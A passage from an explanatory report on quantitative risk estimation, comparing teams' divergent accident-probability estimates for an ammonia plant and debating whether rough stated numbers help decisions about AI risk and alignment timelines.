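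### False precision and unstated estimates

These results support the criticism that a number for a partly specified scenario gives a false impression of precision. Six teams' estimates for a loading arm they had seen differed by a factor of 14,000, so a figure such as 3.7% for an attack that nobody has attempted shouldn't be given to two significant figures. A reader of only one team's report on the ammonia store would have had no reason to suspect that the others disagreed.

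Wisakanto and colleagues reply that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that stating a rough estimate with its reasons gives critics something specific to challenge. Someone who calls a risk merely "plausible" also has a view of how likely it is, but leaves it unstated, so nobody else can examine or correct it.

The seventh ASSURANCE team avoided frequencies and counted how many independent failures an accident would need, treating accidents that needed more failures as less likely. This implicitly treated all safeguards as equally strong. But two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts fail together once in a million, while three that each fail once in ten fail together once in 1,000. Counting makes the three weak safeguards look better, although they let through a thousand times as many accidents. The team's ranking differed sharply from the other teams' rankings,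 which Lauridsen and colleagues attribute to the method ignoring how strong each safeguard is.

The reply is strongest when someone publishes the assumptions and someone else can check them. The organisers of ASSURANCE could explain the 20,000-fold disagreement about the pipe because the teams had written down the lengths they used, and the plant's staff could have measured the pipe. People who disagree about whether a solution to alignment will come before a catastrophe can also write down the dates they expect. This lets them see where they disagree, but they can't measure anything to find out who is right.
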